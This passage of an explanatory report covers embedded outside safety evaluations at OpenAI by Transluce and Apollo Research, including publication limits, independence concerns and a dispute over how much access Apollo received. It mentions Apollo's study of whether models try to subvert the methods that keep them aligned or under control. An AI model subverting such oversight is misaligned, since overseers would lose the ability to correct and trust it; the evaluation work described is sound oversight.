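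Transluce's study has an unusually clear statement of scope, which includes a serious restriction on publication. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about that model. The public report will therefore cover only released models, although the Hugging Face break-in happened before release. Transluce will give its full, unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

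Transluce is taking no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI will cover computing costs and must approve the staff who take part. Under Anthropic's test of independence, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Even without payment or equity, an evaluator that wants to return has an incentive to please the company, because it needs another invitation. Transluce and OpenAI already plan a fuller assessment in early 2027.

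Apollo Research's pilot has led to an open disagreement. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six Apollo Research staff to spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them aligned or under control. They would ask whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect it.

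*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's terms with Apollo. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

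By early December, Apollo was using its right to complain. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result. OpenAI called Meinke's account a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026).

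Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. The announcement that Mowshowitz quotes divides Apollo's work into two stages and offers "selected" models and training checkpoints for the first. The word "selected" is easy to misunderstand. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for setting the scope and resolving disputes, so OpenAI and Apollo may still agree on a broader scope.

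If OpenAI let Apollo examine only part of its models' training, and not how its own staff used the models, Apollo could still publish an accurate report on that part. It might be able to say whether that part of training rewarded subversion. But it would have to list as untested whether the models had attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them. A reader who saw only the headline "Apollo finds no subversion at OpenAI" would not know that this had gone untested.
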